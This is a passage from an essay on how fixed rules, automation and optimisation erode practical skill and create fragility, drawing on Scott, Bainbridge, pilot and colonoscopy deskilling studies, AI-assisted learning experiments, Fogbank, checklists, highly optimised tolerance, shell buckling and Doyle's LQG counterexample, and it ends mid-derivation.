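The missing knowledge may be easy to write down. If the Caterpillar workers had found a better order for assembling a part, an engineer could perhaps have watched them and corrected the manual. The company's problem would then have been a bad manual, which is less serious than depending on skills that can't be written down.

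Strikers also want the rules to fail. When a rule can be read two ways, they can choose the reading that slows work more. A willing newcomer with the same manual would probably do better, so the slowdown reflects lost goodwill as well as unused skill.

Informal practice can make a system more fragile as well as less, because some rules are slow for good reason. Suppose railway staff usually skip part of a brake inspection. Doing it in full will make trains run late, but it may prevent a crash every few years. The shortcut would then be a small case of narrow optimisation by the workers themselves, who save a visible few minutes by giving up a protection that hardly anyone notices.

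A better test of whether rules are enough is a case where people want them to succeed. Machine tools that follow numerical instructions come closer to this, since their backers hoped to do without skilled workers. Scott, relying on the historian David Noble, says the attempt failed because the system had no room for the adjustments an experienced machinist makes for wear, temperature or a slightly different batch of metal. One operator said that all the machines could do automatically was "produce scrap". Numerically controlled tools later became standard in industry, but they still need skilled people to set them up and watch over them.

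### How rules displace skill

Standard rules usually begin to displace practical knowledge when managers restrict workers' discretion. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management", wanted managers to gather the workers' traditional knowledge, reduce it to rules and formulae, and do all the planning themselves. Each worker would carry out a small part of the process. Scott acknowledges that the results were often remarkably efficient, as in the early Ford plants.

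The economist Stephen Marglin argued that a factory owner needs control as well as efficiency, because efficient workers who set their own pace can keep much of the gain. Owners may therefore prefer a less productive method that they can supervise. When they do, pressure for profit or legibility displaces workers' skill, and a better measure of output wouldn't prevent that.

Organisations also change the surroundings to fit the rules better. Scott's example is contract chicken farming. A large firm supplies the chicks and feed, specifies the building and sets the feeding times. After about six weeks, it buys back the birds that meet its standards. One specialist can then inspect a hundred farms with the same checklist. The rules work better because the firm has removed much of the variation that used to require judgement, but the farm now depends on those conditions lasting. Scott cites a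 similar problem with new potato varieties in the Andes, which did well only within a narrow range of conditions. If the weather was too hot or the fertiliser came late, yields fell dramatically, and the varieties usually failed within three or four years.

When people must follow a fixed method, they can no longer learn by trial and error. Scott quotes the agricultural scientist Albert Howard on how forest engineers in Japan controlled erosion. An engineer would build one or more small dams in a valley, wait to see how they affected the stream, and then decide where to build next. A standard plan for the whole valley would avoid the wait, but the engineer would no longer learn from each dam. Similarly, a chicken farmer who must follow a feeding schedule can't find out that another would work better on his land.

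Then experienced people retire or leave, and their replacements never learn by doing the full job. Polanyi gives the example of a medical student, who can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but has to learn to recognise them at the bedside, under a teacher's guidance. If a hospital stopped letting students examine patients, the textbooks would be as good as before, but fewer doctors each year could use them well.

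The loss can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a plant works in crews of five, and one experienced member is enough to deal with an unusual fault. At first everyone is experienced. Each year 10% of the staff leave, and their replacements learn only the written rules. If the plant assigns people to crews at random and the veterans don't forget anything, this is what happens:

| Years after the change | Staff with experience | Crews with at least one experienced member |
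|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 88% |
| 20 | 12% | 48% |
| 30 | 4% | 19% |

After five years, two-fifths of the staff lack the old skill, but almost every crew can still handle the fault. A manager who reviewed the reform then would find lower training costs and no harm. After twenty years, about half the crews can't handle the fault, and few people are left to teach them.

Soviet collective farming may have destroyed practical knowledge in a similar way, but the evidence is mixed. Scott believes that treating farmers like factory hands destroyed many of their skills. At a congress after the political opening of 1989, most of the agricultural specialists favoured breaking up the farms but despaired of what three generations of collective farming had done to the farmers' knowledge and initiative. A woman from Novosibirsk scolded them, saying that people could not have survived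 sixty years of collectivisation without using their wits. Both sides could be right, since farmers who had become expert at meeting quotas with too few supplies might still have lost the skill of running their own farms.

### Four conditions for disaster

Most of the book's great disasters, such as Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of villagers in Tanzania, happened under governments that could ignore objections. Scott argues that four conditions together produce a full-scale disaster, and that each is necessary. Officials must simplify nature and society in order to administer them. They must hold a *high-modernist* ideology, an uncritical faith that experts can redesign life on scientific lines. The state must be authoritarian and willing to impose the design by force, and civil society must be too weak to resist.

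So the disasters don't show what standard rules do by themselves. Scott calls administrative simplification an unremarkable tool of government, as vital to welfare and freedom as to despotism. But coercion helps explain why bad plans ran so long. Where people can complain, vote or quietly ignore an instruction, some of a plan's mistakes become apparent early.

Scott also chose cases that had failed, so they can't show how often such plans fail. To find out, someone would have to list large schemes without knowing how they turned out, then compare those that left room for local judgement with those that didn't. Scott drafted a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American regional development programme, but cut it to shorten the book. It would have added a case from a democracy, but would have done little to show how often such plans fail.

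Scott's argument is also hard to refute, because he can blame a plan's failure on the suppression of metis and credit a plan's survival, as with the planned city of Brasília, to unplanned improvisation. The claim becomes testable only if someone names the important practice beforehand and predicts what will go wrong without it. For example, a port that stopped using pilots should have more groundings, especially in bad weather.

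### When local practice is wrong

Scott writes that the test of metis is practical success. If so, a folk remedy that doesn't work isn't metis, and the claim that metis works is nearly true by definition. But a reformer meets useful and useless customs side by side, and often can't tell them apart without a trial.

Scott concedes that farmers usually experiment without proper controls, so they are prone to false conclusions, and that they can't see what only a laboratory would reveal. He describes variolation, in which healers in Asia, the Middle East and Europe deliberately gave people a mild case of smallpox. Variolation killed 1 to 3% of those treated, whereas an epidemic killed one or two people in six. Edward Jenner's vaccination, introduced in 1798, killed only about 0.1%. Jenner had followed up a girl's remark that cowpox had protected her from smallpox, so the better method came from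 testing a piece of local knowledge.

Scott rejects the charge that local practice is slow to change, arguing that people readily adopt what works. West Africans, for example, made maize, a crop from the Americas, their main staple within perhaps two generations. This answers the charge well for adopting inventions, but less well for making them. People were practising variolation by the sixteenth century at the latest, long before anyone introduced vaccination.

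Local practice can be unjust too. Guilds, castes and men in general have often kept valuable skills to themselves, and written instruction can break such a monopoly. Older sailors among the Bugis, a seafaring people of Indonesia, could wake from deep sleep when the roll of the ship changed. They told an anthropologist that "with charts and compasses, anyone can steer". Scott sees no reason to regret that, or the loss of skills such as using a washboard. He argues only that formal schemes can't work without *some* of the practical knowledge they dismiss, which leaves room to discard much of it.

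### Markets and written skills

Scott considers large-scale capitalism as strong a force for uniformity as the state, except that for capitalists "simplification must pay". He therefore rejects the remedy that readers who agree with Hayek may favour, which is to replace planners with markets. In a market, if tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of people use less of it without needing to know why. A firm whose rules lose money must also eventually change them or close, but the losses have to appear in its accounts first. A port can learn from rising wages that it has too few pilots, but by then it may need years to train more.

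The hardest cases for Scott's argument are those in which someone has written down a tacit skill. He describes a physician around 1900 who could diagnose early syphilis very accurately but didn't know how he did it. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for several weeks, until all three realised that he was responding to a slight tremor of the eyes. The physician had been unable to state his knowledge, as Polanyi described, but it became a rule that anyone with medical training could follow.

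Scott replies that finding the sign in the first place took long clinical experience, and that experienced doctors still decide which tests a patient needs. This is persuasive for medicine as a whole, but for the single task of spotting the tremor, the rule did replace the physician's skill, and patients benefited. A hospital would lose something only if it decided it no longer needed doctors who could notice the next unexplained sign.

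### What is left of the claim

A narrower version of Scott's claim holds despite these objections: replacing practical judgement with fixed rules makes a system more fragile to disturbances that the rules don't cover, if the judgement helped with those disturbances and nothing else replaces it. An instrument, a better rule or a few specialists whom the organisation keeps in practice may replace it. Workers may also quietly keep using their judgement, in which case the rules have displaced less of it than someone reading the manual would think.

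How much is lost when rules replace practical knowledge depends on the job. Scott contrasts a clerk who repeats the same few steps with Red Adair, whose team put out burning oil wells around the world. Scott accepts that fixed routines can be exceptionally efficient as long as a task stays repetitive and predictable, so an office could probably write down nearly everything the clerk does and lose little. Each of Adair's fires was different, and before the Gulf War no other team had much experience of them. For jobs in between, a manager needs to know how often unusual cases come up and how much damage they would do if the people on duty had only the manual.

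## What happens to skill when practice stops

An automated chemical plant still keeps an operator in the control room in case something goes wrong. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes operators less prepared for this role. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, many of which are rare and difficult. Operators used to prepare for these tasks by running the plant all day, but they lose that practice when they only watch a machine run it.

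When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Beginners overcorrect, so the output swings around the target. Fine timing fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years only watching the plant may control it like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant takes more skill than usual to control.

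Even an operator who has forgotten nothing is at a disadvantage when taking over suddenly from an automatic system. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to a sudden alarm has no time for that. Watching the screens doesn't make up for it, because people can't attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

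Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training has to teach general strategies. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

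Her paper is mainly an argument, supported by a few earlier studies. Researchers have since measured what happens to skill in several kinds of work.

### Airline pilots

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. They had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. All had learned to fly by hand on basic instruments, but only two said they ever practised it with the main automatic aids switched off.

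The pilots' hand-flying was still good. On arrival at the airport, they strayed from an assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases when flying by hand on basic instruments and in 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they made more speed errors with some of the automation on (12 of 32) than on basic instruments (2 of 32).

The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Casner and colleagues took away the flight computer, which normally follows the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map, and asked them to navigate by radio beacons.

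| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Recognise the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot got through the whole exercise without an error of this kind. Nearly all could still work the beacon equipment, and the correct course and heading were printed on their charts. Some read out the altitude they should descend to and then didn't descend. They had the written procedure but had lost the habit of checking where they were and what came next.

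The researchers also secretly disabled the automatic warnings and made instruments fail. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were working. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they practised for puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar failures.

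These results don't show directly that automation caused the decline, because nobody had tested the same pilots before they became used to it. Navigating by beacons may be harder than holding a speed. The best reason to suspect forgetting is an older experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), who trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of a flight had deteriorated.

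Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills by actively following what the computer does. But inattentive people may navigate badly whether or not they have lost any skill.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

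In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The date of the examination determined whether the system was on, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

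In the three months before they began using the AI system, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

With AI they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, more than the 22.4% they found without it but still below the original rate. A trial that compared only assisted and unassisted examinations after the system arrived would have shown an improvement with AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some published trials overstate the benefit of AI for this reason.

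But something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed from the earlier ones, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. A record of how long each doctor spent looking would help test this, but the researchers didn't have one.

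The steepest fall, of 12.1 points, was at the centre with the highest starting rate. A centre that has just had three unusually good months will probably do worse in the next three, with or without new equipment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible cause. But the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

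Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Three months is a short time to forget something after doing it for 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues think doctors who get used to the system may become less motivated and less focused without it. Lost attention would harm patients just as much as lost skill, but it should be easier to restore.

Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors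 it was 31.9% before and 36.3% after, but this rise disappeared in a statistical model that allowed for differences between doctors.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved.

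| Study | When doctors worked without AI | Unassisted detection |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Between examinations with AI | Fell by 6 percentage points |
| Pedersen and colleagues | After the AI was removed | No significant change |
| Okumura and colleagues | Between examinations with AI | Did not decline |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear after AI is removed. That would explain their result but not the Japanese one, since the Japanese doctors were also switching between working with and without AI. However, doctors tend to improve with three more years of practice, which could hide some harm from AI.

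The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a loss either. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The interval includes a moderate decline, but not one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The study would also have missed a decline limited to polyps under 5 millimetres. *Reply to Henry and East*, an answer to critics of the Japanese study, says that studies of this question vary too much in period, population and method to support definite conclusions. A randomised trial would help, especially one that also tested whether any loss persisted.

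### Learning while a machine helps

The doctors in the Polish study had learned their job long before AI arrived, but someone who learns with a machine's help may never acquire the skill. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations while they had AI, compared with 31.9% before, but there was no clear sign that they kept this improvement once the AI was gone.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary AI chatbot, some with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, and some with only their books and notes. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the hints scored 127% higher. In an exam without AI, pupils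 who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had received hints did about as well as them.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar problem among adults learning on the job. In the experiment, 52 programmers, mostly junior, learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those randomly given an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. People who asked it to explain things tended to score higher than those who had it write the code, but participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener learners to begin with. The research came from Anthropic, which sells an AI assistant and had no commercial reason to want this result.

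Both experiments tested people soon after they had practised, so they don't show whether the gap lasts for years. They do suggest that good results during assisted work are poor evidence of what someone has learned. The kind of help the machine gives also matters, since the pupils who got hints did better in practice and no worse in the exam.

### Fogbank

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that a country could lose even the skill of designing nuclear weapons as its designers retire. They interviewed weapon designers and concluded that the work depends on judgement that new designers acquire by working beside experienced ones. If design stopped for a generation, documents alone would not preserve that judgement. A later generation would have to reinvent much of it, although knowing that nuclear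 weapons can be built would help.

The United States later had trouble remaking a material code-named Fogbank, which it needed to refurbish an old type of warhead. In *Nuclear Weapons*, the Government Accountability Office (2009), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the responsible agency had last made the material in the 1980s. That agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to do it had retired or left. Remaking the material delayed the programme by at least a year and cost an extra $69 million.

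Better records might have prevented some of the trouble, so this case is only partly about tacit knowledge. But *Fogbank* (2009), an article in the Los Alamos laboratory's weapons journal, reports that the original makers didn't know about something in their process that the material depended on, so they couldn't have written it down or taught it to an apprentice. Steady production would have preserved it anyway, as long as nobody changed the process. The agency eventually made Fogbank again, but the loss was expensive.

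### When formulas and checklists do better

Practice does not always produce good judgement. *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (Meehl, 1954) reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with simple formulas at predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts did substantially better in only 6 to 16% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) also found a modest advantage for formulas.

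A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, which a tired expert may not. It also draws on recorded outcomes that the expert may never hear about. A parole officer who keeps someone in prison doesn't find out whether that person would have reoffended. Twenty years of such work provides little useful practice, because practice improves judgement only if people find out when they were wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009), who had long disagreed about how far to trust experts, agreed that skilled intuition needs regular patterns and a real chance to learn them.

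Meehl also described where a formula can fail. Suppose it correctly predicts every week that a professor will go to the cinema on Tuesday. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. In everyday use, experts tend to see such exceptions too often, so letting them overrule the formula freely often makes the predictions worse. But average accuracy over many ordinary cases is a poor guide to how well the expert or the formula would do in a rare one. Studies like these also compare a formula with people who still make predictions for a living, so they don't measure how well those people would judge after ten years of copying its answers.

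Surgical checklists, by contrast, leave the skilled work to the surgeon. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced a 19-item list at hospitals in eight cities around the world. Surgical teams use it to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study followed more than 7,000 patients, but it compared the same hospitals before and after the list was introduced, so other improvements made at the time could explain part of the change.

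Ontario then had hospitals across the province adopt checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. After the checklists were adopted, the adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Ontario's patients were already much safer than those in the first study, so they had less to gain. Staff can also tick every box without talking to each other, much as Bainbridge's operators could write down readings without noticing them.

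*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial in Norway that introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. This is better evidence that the checklist can help even in a rich country, provided that teams actually use it.

### When losing practice is dangerous

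Written rules and automatic systems work best when the task changes little and people notice errors quickly, because they can then correct the rule before the errors do much harm. If a formula for sorting parcels fails on a new kind of label, staff at the sorting office will know by the evening. Losing the skill of sorting by hand matters little as long as the machines have a backup.

Lost practice is most dangerous in emergencies that are rare and differ from one another. The people on duty rarely face one, so they can't learn to handle them through ordinary work, and the rules can't cover every case. Bainbridge pointed out that some failures take only seconds, which is too fast for anyone to work out what is happening. A plant where such failures can happen needs a reliable automatic response. She thought that if engineers can't build one and the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable,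 nobody should build the plant.

For slower emergencies, much depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a plant handles 100,000 jobs, of which ten turn into emergencies. People who work by hand make 100 ordinary errors and mishandle 10% of emergencies. Automation cuts ordinary errors to 20, but operators who have lost their skill mishandle 40% of emergencies. With regular simulator practice they mishandle 15%. If a mishandled emergency costs as much as 100 ordinary errors, the totals are these:

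| Way of working | Ordinary errors | Mishandled emergencies | Total cost, in ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 100 | 1 | 200 |
| Automated, without practice | 20 | 4 | 420 |
| Automated, with simulator practice | 20 | 1.5 | 170 |

In this example, automation is worth having only if the plant also pays for simulator practice. If a mishandled emergency were no worse than an ordinary error, automation would be far better than working by hand even without that practice.

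A short trial of automation can mislead managers. Over the first 10,000 jobs, the automated plant would probably have about two ordinary errors instead of ten. Even if the operators had already lost their skill, the trial would have roughly a two-in-three chance of including no mishandled emergency.

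## Engineered systems: robust to expected faults, fragile to others

The automatic controllers that Bainbridge's operators monitored can themselves be fragile, sometimes because their designers optimised them so closely. Unlike foresters and hospital managers, engineers often write down the exact quantity they want to minimise, so they can calculate how much protection the optimal design leaves, and against what.

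### Dividing protection between two faults

Suppose a plant can suffer several kinds of fault, and its owner has a fixed budget for protection. Fault $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of all faults and receives a share $r_i$ of the budget. When it happens it causes a loss of $1/r_i$, so doubling the protection halves the damage. The owner wants the lowest expected loss per fault, which means minimising

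$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{r_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i r_i=1 .$$

Adding protection against fault $i$ reduces the expected loss at the rate $p_i/r_i^2$. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every fault, since otherwise the owner could reduce the loss further by moving protection from one fault to another. So $r_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$, and a fault that is 100 times rarer gets a tenth of the protection.

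With two faults that make up 99% and 1% of the total, the results are:

| Design | Share of budget (common, rare) | Loss from the common fault | Loss from the rare fault | Expected loss | Expected loss if the chances are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal protection | 50%, 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lowest expected loss | 91%, 9% | 1.10 | 10.95 | 1.20 | 10.85 |
| Lowest expected squared loss | 82%, 18% | 1.22 | 5.63 | 1.26 | 5.58 |

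The design with the lowest expected loss improves on equal protection by 40%, but it makes the loss from the rare fault more than five times as large. If the owner has swapped the two faults' probabilities by mistake, the expected loss is 10.85, compared with 2 under equal protection. A much smaller mistake is enough to make equal protection the better choice, because it has the lower expected loss once the "rare" fault makes up more than about 9% of faults instead of 1%.

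The third design suits an owner who particularly dislikes large losses. Its expected loss is only 5% above the minimum, yet the rare fault causes about half the loss that it does in the second design.

This calculation is a small case of the theory in *Highly optimized tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1999), which covers systems that engineers or natural selection have tuned to perform well in uncertain conditions. Carlson and Doyle argue that such systems are efficient and cope well with the uncertainties they were designed for, but are hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* (Manning, Carlson and Doyle) derives the general rule that $r_i$ is proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in which damage spreads. The two-fault example has $d=1$.

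The square-root rule follows exactly from four assumptions: the probabilities are known, the budget is fixed, the loss is $1/r$, and the owner cares only about the average loss. Real systems may not resemble this model.

### Where the very large losses come from

Carlson and Doyle's main model is a forest on a grid, where each site holds a tree or is empty. Sparks land more often in some places than in others. A spark that hits a tree burns it and every tree connected to it. A forester who knows these odds chooses which sites to leave empty so that as many trees as possible survive on average.

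If the forester planted trees at random above a certain critical density, they would link up across the whole grid, and one spark could burn most of them. An optimised forest can be denser than that because lines of empty sites divide it into patches. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), a review, describes a version in which the amount of optimisation can be adjusted. With no optimisation the trees stand at random, and near the maximum almost every tree planted survives an average fire.

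The forester puts most of the firebreaks where sparks are common, so fires there stay small. The patches are large where sparks are rare, so the occasional fires there are large too. By the square-root rule, a fault that is 100 times rarer causes a loss ten times as large. On a bell curve, by contrast, a one-in-10,000 outcome is only 1.6 times as far from the average as a one-in-100 outcome.

With many kinds of fault, this produces a *power law*, in which the chance of a loss of at least $l$ falls off as $l^{-\alpha}$ for some fixed $\alpha$. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the forest model and found that fire sizes still follow a power law when the sparks are spread out on a bell curve instead.

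The optimised forest also depends heavily on intact firebreaks. A single tree growing in a gap can join two large patches. In a sparse random forest, one extra tree would rarely matter much.

The evidence that real systems work this way is weaker than the mathematics. In two dimensions, the model that Newman and colleagues solved gives $\alpha=3/2$, whereas records of real forest fires give about $1/2$. Raising the size threshold fourfold halves the number of fires above it if $\alpha$ is $1/2$, but cuts it to an eighth if $\alpha$ is $3/2$. Manning and colleagues show that a related model, in which firebreaks are scarce, does give $1/2$, and they report good agreement with data on wildfires, web file sizes and power cuts. However, because this family of models can give either exponent, matching one of them is weaker evidence for it. Models with no designer can also produce power laws, so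 a power law in the data doesn't show that the system was optimised.

Few complex systems have a single planner, either. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) raises this objection and partly answers it by noting that trial-and-error and evolutionary versions of the forest model give similar results. It also extends the model to many planners, each pursuing their own interest.

Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Complexity and robustness*, made the stronger claim that specialised structure and "robust yet fragile" behaviour are inevitably intertwined. Newman and colleagues give a reason to doubt that disastrous losses, at least, are inevitable. They made the forester averse to risk, much like the owner in the third row of the table. In a forest of 128 by 128 sites, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate aversion and to 0.888 with strong aversion, but very large fires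 became much rarer and the loss of the whole forest became impossible. They conjecture that a broken firebreak would also do less damage in such a forest, because its largest patches are smaller. They also warn that avoiding large losses could reduce yield more in other models.

### Structures that can fail in two ways at once

Builders of thin metal structures met the problem of small flaws long before anyone simulated it on a grid. A thin wall is far stiffer against squeezing than against bending, so it can store a lot of energy under compression while hardly changing shape, then release it suddenly by folding, which engineers call *buckling*.

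*Buckling of Shells*, a survey by Bushnell (1981), explains that how much flaws matter depends on what happens just after buckling begins. An ordinary column or flat plate can usually keep carrying its load while it bends a little further, but a thin cylinder squeezed from its ends can't, because the load it can support drops as the buckle grows. A slightly dented cylinder therefore collapses at a lower load than a perfect one.

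Optimisation can make a structure more sensitive to flaws by making it prone to several kinds of buckling at once. Take an upright square tube with thin walls. It can bow as a whole, or its walls can ripple. If the amount of metal is fixed, a wider tube has thinner walls. The load at which it bows rises with the square of the width, while the load at which the walls ripple falls with the fourth power. In the table, 100 is the greatest load that a perfect tube could carry:

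| Width, relative to the best | Load at which it bows | Load at which its walls ripple | Strength if perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 152 | 81 |
| 0.97 | 94 | 113 | 94 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.10 | 121 | 68 | 68 |

A compressed metal tube can buckle by bowing along its length or by rippling in its walls. At any width except the best, one kind of buckling happens first, and the metal that guards against the other is partly wasted. Removing this waste produces a tube that bows and ripples at the same load. But a real tube is never quite straight, and its walls are never quite flat. Near that load, slight ripples make the tube less stiff, so it bows more easily. Bowing squeezes one side harder, which deepens the ripples there.

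J. M. T. Thompson and G. W. Hunt are most associated with this warning about optimised structures. *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints* (Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala, 2016) cites their books for it and gives stiffened plates as a classic example. These plates remain stable after buckling when the loads that cause two kinds of buckling are far apart, but become highly unstable after buckling as those loads approach each other.

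For one common class of structure there is a formula for the damage. If a perfect column would carry a load $\lambda_c$, a column that starts with a small tilt $\theta_0$ carries at most

$$\lambda_{\max}=\lambda_c\left(1-c\,\theta_0^{2/3}\right),$$

where $c$ depends on the design. Suppose $c$ is 10. A tilt of 1 millimetre per metre then costs 10% of the strength. Building the column eight times more precisely reduces the loss only to 2.5%, a quarter of what it was, so accurate manufacture helps less than one might hope.

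The Dutch engineer W. T. Koiter derived the two-thirds power mathematically for small flaws in elastic structures that become unstable whichever way they buckle. Optimised structures tend to be sensitive to flaws, but this is a rule of experience rather than a mathematical result, because the sensitivity depends on how the different kinds of buckling interact.

Bushnell describes the collapse of a 38-metre steel water tower in Belgium in 1972, while people were filling it for the first time. By his account, the conical part of the tank buckled first. Calculations put the loads for two different ways of failing within about 5% of each other. He suggests that the two loads were also close in more than 100 wine tanks that buckled in a Californian earthquake in 1980, some evenly all round and others unevenly. These collapses don't show that anyone had optimised the tower or the tanks until the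 two loads met.

Designers can avoid much of the danger by giving up a little ideal strength. In the table, making the tube 3% narrower reduces its ideal strength by 6% but puts the two loads 20% apart. Whether that gap is enough depends on the structure.

A more systematic method is to include flaws in the optimisation. Kouhia and colleagues did this for a simple model of a column, looking for designs with both low material cost and low sensitivity to an initial tilt. The best designs used the weakest grade of metal allowed, in the stockiest shape. For a light load, there was still some trade-off between cost and sensitivity. For a load ten times larger, a single design had both the lowest cost and the lowest sensitivity.

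The column could be both cheap and tolerant of flaws because of the model's assumption that weaker metal costs less in proportion to its strength. However, the column had to be thicker, which matters little in a warehouse but a lot in an aircraft.

### The best controller for a cost function

Two decades before he worked on highly optimised tolerance, John Doyle published a short example that troubled control engineers. It concerned the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) method of designing a controller. The engineer supplies a linear model of the machine, the strength of the random noise, and a measure that combines squared errors with squared control effort. The method gives the controller that minimises the average of this measure.

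An LQG controller combines a *Kalman filter*, which estimates the state of the machine from noisy sensor readings, with a *regulator*, which chooses an action from that estimate. If the sensors measured every relevant quantity perfectly, the regulator alone would be guaranteed to stabilise the system even if the actuator, the part that moves the machine, were half or twice as strong as the model assumes. Engineers wondered whether a similar guarantee held when the controller had to rely on estimates.

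In 1978 Doyle showed that none does. His machine has two quantities to control, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a sensor that measures only the first:

$$\dot{x}_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot{x}_2=x_2+mu+w,\qquad y=x_1+v .$$

$u$ is the controller's action, $w$ is a random disturbance of intensity $\sigma$, $y$ is the sensor reading and $v$ is sensor noise of intensity 1. The controller is designed to minimise the average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$, so a larger $q$ puts more weight on accuracy relative to effort. The actuator's real strength is $m$, which the model sets to exactly 1.

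The optimal gains, which set how strongly the regulator acts on the estimate and how strongly the filter corrects it, are

$$f=2+\sqrt{4+q}\qquad\text{and}\qquad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

The system can be stable only if $1+(1-m)df$ is positive, in other words if

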